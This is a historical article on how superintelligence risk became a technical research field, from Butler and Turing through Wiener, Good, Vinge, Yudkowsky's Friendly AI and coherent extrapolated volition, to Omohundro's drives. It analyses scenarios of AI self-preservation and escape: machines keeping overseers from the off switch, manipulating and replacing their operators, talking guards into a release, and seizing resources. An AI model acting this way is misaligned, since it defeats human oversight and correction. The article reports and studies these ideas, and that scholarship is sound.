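# How superintelligence risk became a technical research concern, and how its vocabulary spread

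## What "superintelligence" and the words around it mean

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has built one. Essayists and mathematicians have warned since the nineteenth century that machines might surpass their makers, and since about 2000 researchers have worked on how to keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. At different times they have called this work Friendly AI, AI safety and AI alignment, often without agreeing on what the names meant. The word "superintelligence" has spread from philosophy papers to newspapers, company announcements and politics.

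### Definitions

The usual definition comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", and it does worse than a single brain at many tasks.

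Superintelligence requires a wide range of abilities as much as a high level of ability. The chess program on an ordinary phone is superhuman at chess and can beat the world champion, but it cannot plan a birthday party or talk two neighbours out of a quarrel. A superintelligence would do all three better than the best person at each.

A more recent definition is stricter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, compares the machine with large groups of people instead of individuals. In its example, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and perhaps ten times faster. The report fixes the year because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group free to use any tool could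 in theory build a superintelligence and let it do the work. A machine that outdid every individual expert but not a whole research field would therefore be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by this one. Even a machine that met both definitions would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physical and computational limits apply to any intellect.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, but its definitions differ more. Genewein and colleagues mean a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them, because current AI is. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring these on a scale from 0 to 100% with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Goldfeder, Wyder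 and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the term. They doubt that humans are general, and prefer to aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, a goal close to superintelligence. AGI was once a term for technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, but its meaning has since shifted, so a claim that AGI is near is hard to interpret unless the speaker defines the term.

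One way around the problem is to treat intelligence as a scale with no sharp thresholds. Genewein and colleagues borrow a measure from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate this score in full, but it does put the terms in order. AGI is one region of the scale, superintelligence is well above it, and at the top is a theoretical ideal that real machines can only approach.

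An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. A contributor to the website Edge described the usual version, in which people build a "seed AI" that is easy to modify, the seed AI makes a smarter version of itself, and that more capable version repeats the step. The idea alarms people because the improvement could be very fast. Suppose that AI ability doubles in a year and that every doubling halves the time needed for the next. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues regard it as a strong assumption over any long period, because shortages and diminishing returns normally slow growth well before it runs away, though nobody knows where that point lies for AI research.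 They also describe routes to superintelligence that need no explosion, such as more computing power, new kinds of AI, or very large groups of AI systems working together. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that AI was speeding up research and that, according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if humanity survived, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition goes beyond extinction because people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave survivors. This wider definition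 is somewhat vague, because anyone who uses it must judge how much a future would have been worth.

The US executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" (SI) differs from the senses of "superintelligence" described above. Since September 2026, the executive branch has used it for everything the law already calls artificial intelligence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so a program that recommends films counts as SI.

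### What makes a danger a technical problem

Treating a danger as a technical problem requires stating a property the machine should have, showing why that property is hard to secure, and proposing work on securing it. The novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, but he did not name a property that would prevent this. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a story about a maker who loses control of a creation, also doesn't suggest anything an engineer could try.

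The off switch illustrates the difference. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, summarises work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine with a shut-down button. The property they want is easy to state: the machine should let its overseers press the button and should not press it itself. Suppose the machine chooses whichever action has the highest expected score, and its designers must decide what score it gets for being shut down.

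- If shut-down scores lower than carrying on, the machine does better by keeping people away from the button.
- If shut-down scores higher, it does better by behaving so badly that people have to press it.
- If the designers try to make the machine indifferent between the two, Burden reports, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shut-down whenever they do not pay off.

Each obvious setting fails for a reason that other researchers can check. Soares and colleagues called the missing property "corrigibility", meaning that overseers can correct the system, and proposed it as a research topic.

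Some cases fall in between. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. In that form it is a story, but Burden also recounts a version in which the designers ask for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shut-down. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment instead. This version contains a property the machine should have (stopping when the job is done) and an argument that the simple way of securing it fails, but no proposal for what to do.

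A danger can pass the test without being real. The argument about the off switch assumes a machine that maximises an expected score, and Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave like that. Whether a superintelligence would is an open question. A sceptic can therefore accept that the problem is well posed but doubt that anyone will build the machine it describes. A warning with no technical content may also turn out to be right. The test is useful for a history of research because it identifies when other people could start working on the problem.

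### People and groups

I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He was a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later stopped trying to build it and concentrated on the dangers, though Burden could not establish exactly when. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

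Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public.

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He argues that a machine's objective should match human values, and he calls this match value alignment. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had come to the subject from outside computer science departments, so other AI researchers found it hard to ignore support from someone of Russell's standing.

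Paul Christiano worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, usually called intent alignment. An AI is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds.

AI ethics researchers study the harms of systems already in use, such as face recognition that works worse on darker skin. Several have criticized talk of superintelligence, which they think draws attention and money away from those harms. The best known are Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and the linguist Emily Bender. Burden, who studies existential safety, also uses their phrase for language models, "stochastic parrots".

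### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler predicts in *Darwin among the Machines* that machines will hold supremacy over the world. |
| 1951 | Alan Turing writes that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion". |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge's essay popularises the term "singularity" and raises the possibility of human extinction. |
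| 1998 | Bostrom publishes a definition of superintelligence. |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute changes its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | Nate Soares and colleagues publish their paper on corrigibility and the shut-down button. |
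| May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and public figures sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
| October 2025 | Hundreds of public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence. |
| September 2026 | President Trump orders US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". |
| November 2026 | Croxton reports that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. |

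### Kinds of evidence

Early texts prove that an author had an idea by a certain date, but seldom that anyone acted on it. The founding technical papers state their problems exactly, but their authors also wrote them to win support. Organisations' own records are the best source for dates. For example, Burden puts the Singularity Institute's change of name in 2012, while the institute announced it on 30 January 2013. But those records contain only what the organisation chose to publish. Participants can explain motives that no document mentions, but they do so years later and often have a stake in the answer. A definition in a research paper applies to that paper, and colleagues may have used the word differently. Interviewers usually reach only a few people, and critical historians tend to select material that suits their argument. Anyone who counts papers must choose search terms, which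 is difficult when the terms are changing. Survey results depend on who replies and how they understand the question. Lawyers and press offices help shape company and government documents, so these are a poor guide to what the people inside believe.

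## Warnings in print before there was a research programme, 1863 to 1993

### Machines as successors

Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as a young man in New Zealand, soon after it came out in 1859. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, describes a dialogue on Darwin that Butler published anonymously in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. In June 1863 he sent the newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

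Butler compared the development of machines to evolution. Machines had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals and plants had developed, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and this power would in time be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that machines would one day rule the world and that only the date was uncertain. People would then live as horses and dogs do, probably in some comfort, because machines would still need people to repair them and build new ones. Butler allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without help, since people had an interest in bringing that about.

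Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He added that anyone who called this impossible was admitting that people were already slaves. His jokes about courtship between steam engines make it hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. An engineer would find nothing in the letter to work on. The only research he suggested was classifying machines into genera and species, which he left to people with a better education.

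Alan Turing had stronger grounds for expecting machines to rival people, because by 1951 he could point to working computers. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk for BBC radio, he explained that a digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results, by calculating what that machine would print. If a brain is a machine of this kind, a computer with the right program would behave like a brain. The argument holds only if a brain's behaviour can in principle be calculated and the computer has enough speed and storage. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

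Near the end of the broadcast, Turing turned to people who simply disliked the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might think better than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines in their place by turning off the power at the right moments, the species would still feel humbled. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which worries nobody because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer, he said, and if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. This account follows his script, since no recording of Turing survives (The Aperiodical, *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts*, 2018). The Turing Archive's *Can digital computers think?* (1951) lists the typescript and dates the broadcast to 15 May 1951.

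A second text from the same year, Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, is blunter. Turing wrote that machines, once they had started to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes the essay in a timeline of early warnings about AI. (lukeprog is a pseudonym of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.) The essay was published only after Turing's death, so it cannot have spread the idea among readers in 1951.

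He had been more dismissive a year earlier. In Turing (1950), the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence, he considered the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, and recommended consolation instead of a refutation. He also predicted that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and change their own programs to achieve a purpose more effectively, but he did not connect this with the dreadful consequences. He proposed research on making a machine think, which he expected to resemble teaching, but none on keeping the machine under control.

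### Machines with the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to describing a technical problem. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) drew on existing draughts programs. The simplest gave fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. Newer programs reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to best fit the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had full control of them.

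Wiener's argument requires only that a machine be faster than people, not cleverer. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but if that takes longer than the task itself, their criticism comes too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before stopping. An off switch is not enough either, because the person holding it has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because the body sends no information about its own position.

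Wiener also warned that even ordinary automation could grant a request to the letter, as magic does in stories, and harm the person who made it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Similarly, an owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. Bostrom's paperclip factory has the same fault on a far larger scale.

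Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. A machine's makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would kill everyone. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. His general rule was that, when people cannot interfere with a fast machine, they had "better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

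Wiener identified a property to secure and two reasons why it is hard to secure. A researcher in 1960 could have started work on the question of purposes, but Wiener offered no method. He asked scientists to use their imagination to foresee where new machines might lead. He doubted that any complete solution existed, because people want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He wrote that slave-owners had wanted the same two things from their slaves.

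Part of his point had already appeared in fiction. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), as lukeprog's timeline describes it, machines ordered to serve, obey and protect people do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good first set out his argument several years before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, after which "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good did not discuss why that instruction is harder than it looks, as Williamson's story shows it to be.

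Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such a machine was within reach. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them in human form, so he reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the potential of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Isaac Newton only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. His guess for the date was 1978. He cited his own 1951 remarks in a statistical journal for the idea of "explosive" progress, so Burden's history is too late in dating the first statement of the intelligence explosion to the 1965 paper.

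The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of that paper is about the brain, because Good expected the first such machine to use huge artificial neural networks and wanted a theory of how they would behave. He also opened with a claim that the survival of humanity depends on building the machine early. The argument itself takes up only a few sentences, which Burden quotes. Its steps are these:

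1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

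The first step is a definition and the second is plainly true, but the third does not follow from them, because a machine that designs better than any person may still be unable to design anything better than itself. Someone defending Good could reply that since people built the first machine, a far superior designer should be able to build a better one. That is plausible, but it fails if the first machine is already as good as machines can be. The reply is also weaker if thousands of engineers built the machine together, because Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, not with a large team.

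Good had noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine able to design its own replacement might not want to. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Most of the danger lies in the condition in the fifth step, which gets the least attention. Good planned to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Its advice may be useful if it is already obedient and honest, but people need that advice most when the machine is neither, and then they cannot rely on it. Some later quotations also omit the condition. For instance, organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good stops at the last invention that people need ever make, so his warning reads as a promise.

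Good returned to control in 1970, in a paper that lukeprog quotes at length. Some people, including Turing in his broadcast, had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good argued that this safeguard would fail because the machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing well-paid older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or, if necessary, imprisoned. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Soares and colleagues treated a similar problem mathematically 45 years later. Good had no such mathematics, and in 1982 he was still considering building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

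### From a better machine to an explosion

Good's argument is not a proof, although a book extract on Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". Its weak point is the fourth step. Even if the third step always holds, and every machine designs a better successor, what happens next depends on how much better each successor is.

The table shows two series of machines, each starting with an ability of 1. In the first series, every generation is 50% better than the last. In the second, the first gain is also 50%, but each later gain is half the one before it (25%, 12.5% and so on).

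| Generations after the first machine | Gains of 50% every time | Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5%, ... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 2.38 |

The series with constant gains grows without limit, while the one with halving gains keeps rising but levels off at about 2.4 times its starting value. Both satisfy Good's first three steps, so those steps cannot establish that there will be an explosion.

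Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling either. Ability stays below some ceiling if the gains add up to a finite number, and grows without limit if they do not. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to 1, so ability levels off. But if the gains are a half, a quarter, a sixth, an eighth and so on, they have no finite total, and ability reaches about 11 times its starting level after 100 generations and 113 times after 10,000.

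The time between generations matters as well. If each generation were 50% more able than the last and took ten years, machines would become 58 times as able in a century, which is fast by historical standards but hardly a runaway. If each took a week, the same gain would take ten weeks. Good gave no figures for the size of the gains or the time between generations, so his "unquestionably" is too strong.

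Good knew about some of these objections. In the 1962 paper he accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and he suggested in a footnote that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown company. One of the book's editors added a note that some scientific problems might take even a very good AI a very long time. In the paper, Good used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than any science had ever seen, which could happen even if ability later levelled off.

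A ceiling would not make the machine safe. By definition the first machine already far surpasses every individual person, so a series that stops at 2.4 times its ability still ends with a machine that people might be unable to control. Intelligence has no accepted unit of measurement, and the numbers serve only to test the logic of the argument. Good's forecasts have held up less well than his logic, since nobody built his machine by 1978 or by the end of the twentieth century, though in 1965 he had thought it more likely than not that it would be built within the century.

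### The "singularity"

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in history goes back to a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early computer. Ulam recalled in 1958 that they had discussed ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, for example by becoming infinite. Von Neumann had died the year before, and Ulam was paraphrasing his friend from memory, so it is not clear which of them chose the word or how much weight von Neumann put on it.

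There is nothing in the remark about machines cleverer than people. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted it in 1993 and wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, while for Vinge superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". In lectures in 1949, which lukeprog also quotes, von Neumann had come closer to Good's idea. He argued that simple automata can build only things simpler than themselves, but that above a certain level of complexity each automaton could build more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive". He was discussing how machines might reproduce, and drew no conclusion about danger.

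Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's argument. He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge described several routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. His main evidence was that computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, which is some reason to expect faster machines but does not show that they will be more intelligent than people. Although the thirty years ended in 2023, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so the forecast as a whole is not yet wrong.

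Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain how quickly change would follow. Animals solve new problems only about as fast as natural selection does, while people can test plans in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. A more intelligent being might make a similar leap, and could then create still more intelligent beings in less time. The analogy makes sudden change more believable, but like Good's version it leaves out how large each gain would be.

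Vinge said more than Good about what would not work. In a passage quoted in lukeprog's timeline, he argued that locking the machine up would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He thought stopping development would fail too, because people and countries compete. People could choose only the conditions in which the first such machine appeared, which he compared to giving the small push that starts an avalanche. He did not say which conditions would be good. Others could examine his argument about confinement, but he offered it as a reason to give up on confinement, not as a subject for research.

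Vinge's essay and the books of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the singularity well known. Kurzweil was more optimistic and more specific than Vinge, predicting 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in the twenty-first century and a singularity in 2045. Burden reports that the British astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed both men at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Burden considers Rees's scepticism reasonable because nobody had yet given these ideas a formal framework or supported them with observations.

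The comparison to religion is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a few trend lines to predict an event's exact date. It is a weaker objection to Good's argument, because a resemblance to religion does not show which premise is false. The question of how quickly the gains shrink is a more serious challenge to his argument.

### Founders or adopted ancestors

A dated text proves that an idea was available, but later researchers may have thought of it themselves or heard it from somebody else. Citations are better evidence of influence, although people also cite old works to make a new field seem more established.

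There is strong evidence that Good influenced later writers, because readers can trace his idea by name from one author to the next. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence with an added "may", writing that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He added that the machine might instead make people redundant. Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom later built on it.

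Even so, Good's published work did not start a field, although anyone who wanted to work on the problem in 1970 could have done so. In a paper that year, he called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. No such association appeared then. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, initially to build advanced AI.

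Turing influenced Good, who had worked with him. In 1962 Good cited Turing's 1950 paper for the idea that a computer might think, but the citation does not mention Turing's remarks about machines taking control.

Butler's readers mostly had other interests, although Wiener named him in 1960 and complained that people had laughed at his prediction. The Press returned to the letter in 1935, as Papers Past's *Darwin Among the Machines* shows, but as literary history, since Butler had developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*. Lewis Mumford, a critic of modern technology, discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* in 1970, according to the blog post *darwin among the machines*. The blogger at Rough Type had long known the letter mainly from quotations in George Dyson's book of the same title. None of this links Butler to the people who later started research on AI risk.

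lukeprog's timeline is the best evidence of how that community identified its predecessors. It begins with Butler and puts many of the old works under headings that use terms from lukeprog's own time. The entry for Williamson's story, for example, carries Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation", which means doing what someone asked in a way they would hate. When a reader asked whether the history was worth the effort, lukeprog answered that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea he did not already know from elsewhere. He had not found one. He and his colleagues evidently had the ideas before he looked for their origins.

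The timeline also leaves out Wiener's essay, as does Burden's account of the early ideas. Of these texts, Wiener's explains most clearly why a machine's purpose matters, and later writers on alignment often treat it as a source. Its absence from a careful list in 2012 suggests that the community adopted him late. Pueyo, an outside critic, wrote *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), which also traces the current framing of the subject, with hostile and friendly machines as the two possibilities, only as far back as Yudkowsky in 2001. Burden writes that twentieth-century speculations had a profound influence on later thinkers, which is well supported for Good and Vinge but much less so for the others.

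Some of the early discussion may be lost. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, started an email list in 1991, and according to lukeprog, many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first came up there. He believed that the posts from before 1998 were private. A reader then noticed that the archive went back to 1996, but it still lacks the first five years, when subscribers would have first read Vinge's essay.

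## The papers and books that stated a technical problem, 2000 to 2014

### From a race to a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence and only later came to think that it might kill everyone. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced some new web pages on a mailing list. He wrote that one of them offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*).

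*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out a schedule for building a superhuman AI. Volunteers would write the core of a seed AI as open-source software, an industry would grow up around it, and a new non-profit would pay for the final stage. Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first to prevent this.

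The institute he founded in July 2000 later gave another reason. MIRI (2024) says its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The two reasons fit together, because outrunning nanotechnology with an AI makes sense only if the AI will use its power well.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in stages. In September 2000 he took a break from a longer paper to write a short one about making an AI friendly. Eight months later he announced the first version in *“Friendly AI” appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The paper had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it belonged to. He still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

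In late 2002, Yudkowsky resolved to build no AI until he knew it was safe, according to his blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). While writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces certain outcomes to happen, he had begun to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards some outcome, whatever it may be. He then looked back at an AI design of his from 1997 and saw that it would have steered the future towards all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and that humanity would have died in the process.

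MIRI puts the change around 2003, which roughly agrees with Yudkowsky's own date. Both dates depend on memory, and Yudkowsky admitted that autumn to being unsure of both the order and the year of these events. Texts from the time are firmer evidence, and they show that he was working on safety by early 2001, before the date he gives for his change of mind. He therefore spent at least a year and a half treating safety as important without letting it delay his plans.

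Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, doubted the new strategy. He argued in a comment on the 2008 post that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected a solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, which is true but doesn't address Legg's worry that a less careful group would build powerful AI first.

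### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky set out his first full theory of Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work of nearly 300 pages. He defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world and however much it improves after that. Because this must remain true as the AI improves, the definition rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed.

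Yudkowsky chose his assumptions as a bridge engineer would, planning for too many heavy lorries rather than the light traffic that a cautious forecast of toll income would assume. He assumed that an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. He thought a very fast rise was the most likely case, but argued that it deserved attention even if it was improbable, since a 0.1% chance of a disaster for six billion people puts as many lives at stake, on average, as a certain disaster for six million.

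He divided the work into three problems:

- **Content** is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, for example whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it.
- **Acquisition** is building an AI that can learn what is friendly.
- **Structure** is building an AI that wants to learn it.

Most people who discuss machine morality argue about content. Yudkowsky thought content was nearly useless without acquisition and structure, and he regarded structure as the only problem unique to Friendly AI. Acquisition might be harder in absolute terms, but a machine clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. It might still have no reason to use that ability to learn what people value.

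Yudkowsky proposed making the machine's goal provisional. A machine with a fixed goal treats a programmer's correction as an obstacle, because a changed machine will do less to achieve that goal. In his design, as Burden summarises it, the AI aims to become friendlier and treats its present idea of friendliness as a belief that experience can revise, so a correction gives it useful information about the goal it is already pursuing. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people must give a machine the right purpose. Yudkowsky added that they will almost certainly get it wrong at first, so the machine must help them correct it.

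He did not prove that a machine built this way would keep accepting corrections as it rewrote itself. Whether it would depends on whether the programmers can correctly specify what counts as evidence about friendliness, and a mistake there could prevent the machine from learning about it. He later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, including this book.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

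In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) reorganised the problem into three tasks: keeping an AI's goal stable while it modifies itself, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying a goal that does not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the first was fairly straightforward in theory and the last was the hardest. For instance, programmers with a kind aim might train a machine to make people smile, but the machine might instead pursue only the shape of a smile and fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

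Most of the essay is about the second task, choosing what the AI should do. Yudkowsky began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, so someone who wanted to help would give him what he would have asked for if he had known the facts. Yudkowsky called this Fred's "volition", as opposed to his decision.

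Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone at once. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes strongly agree. A firm and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen.

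Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point rather than a permanent government. The AI would first work out what humanity would want it to be, and could then replace itself with that or shut itself down. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it should fail visibly and do nothing. He did not want the programmers' moral opinions to carry any special weight, and he complained that no other proposal he had seen allowed for the programmers being wrong.

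Yudkowsky admitted in the published text that the essay was already out of date. Two days after writing it, he realised that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved his rules about how much agreement an action needs from the procedure to the description, because leaving them in the procedure could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

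Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) specifies the machine's aim more carefully than "the aim of serving human beings", the instruction that I. J. Good thought sufficient in 1959. It is much less exact about how the machine would find the answer. In his example of a person named Fred, Yudkowsky described the step from a reading of Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated". Burden notes that Yudkowsky also left open how much agreement counts as coherence, and describes CEV as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. Two programmers could follow it faithfully and build machines that gave different answers.

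### Omohundro's drives

After Yudkowsky had asked what a good goal would be, Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, considered what a machine would do with almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, he argued that a wide range of capable systems would tend to improve themselves, act more rationally, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives".

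A drive in this sense is a tendency that follows from a machine's planning, rather than an urge that someone builds in. Suppose a machine's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible, and it can predict how its actions will affect itself and the board. It will win no more games after someone switches it off, so plans that keep it running score higher. More computing power would help it play better, so plans that get it more computers also score higher. The same reasoning would apply if its goal were to translate poetry.

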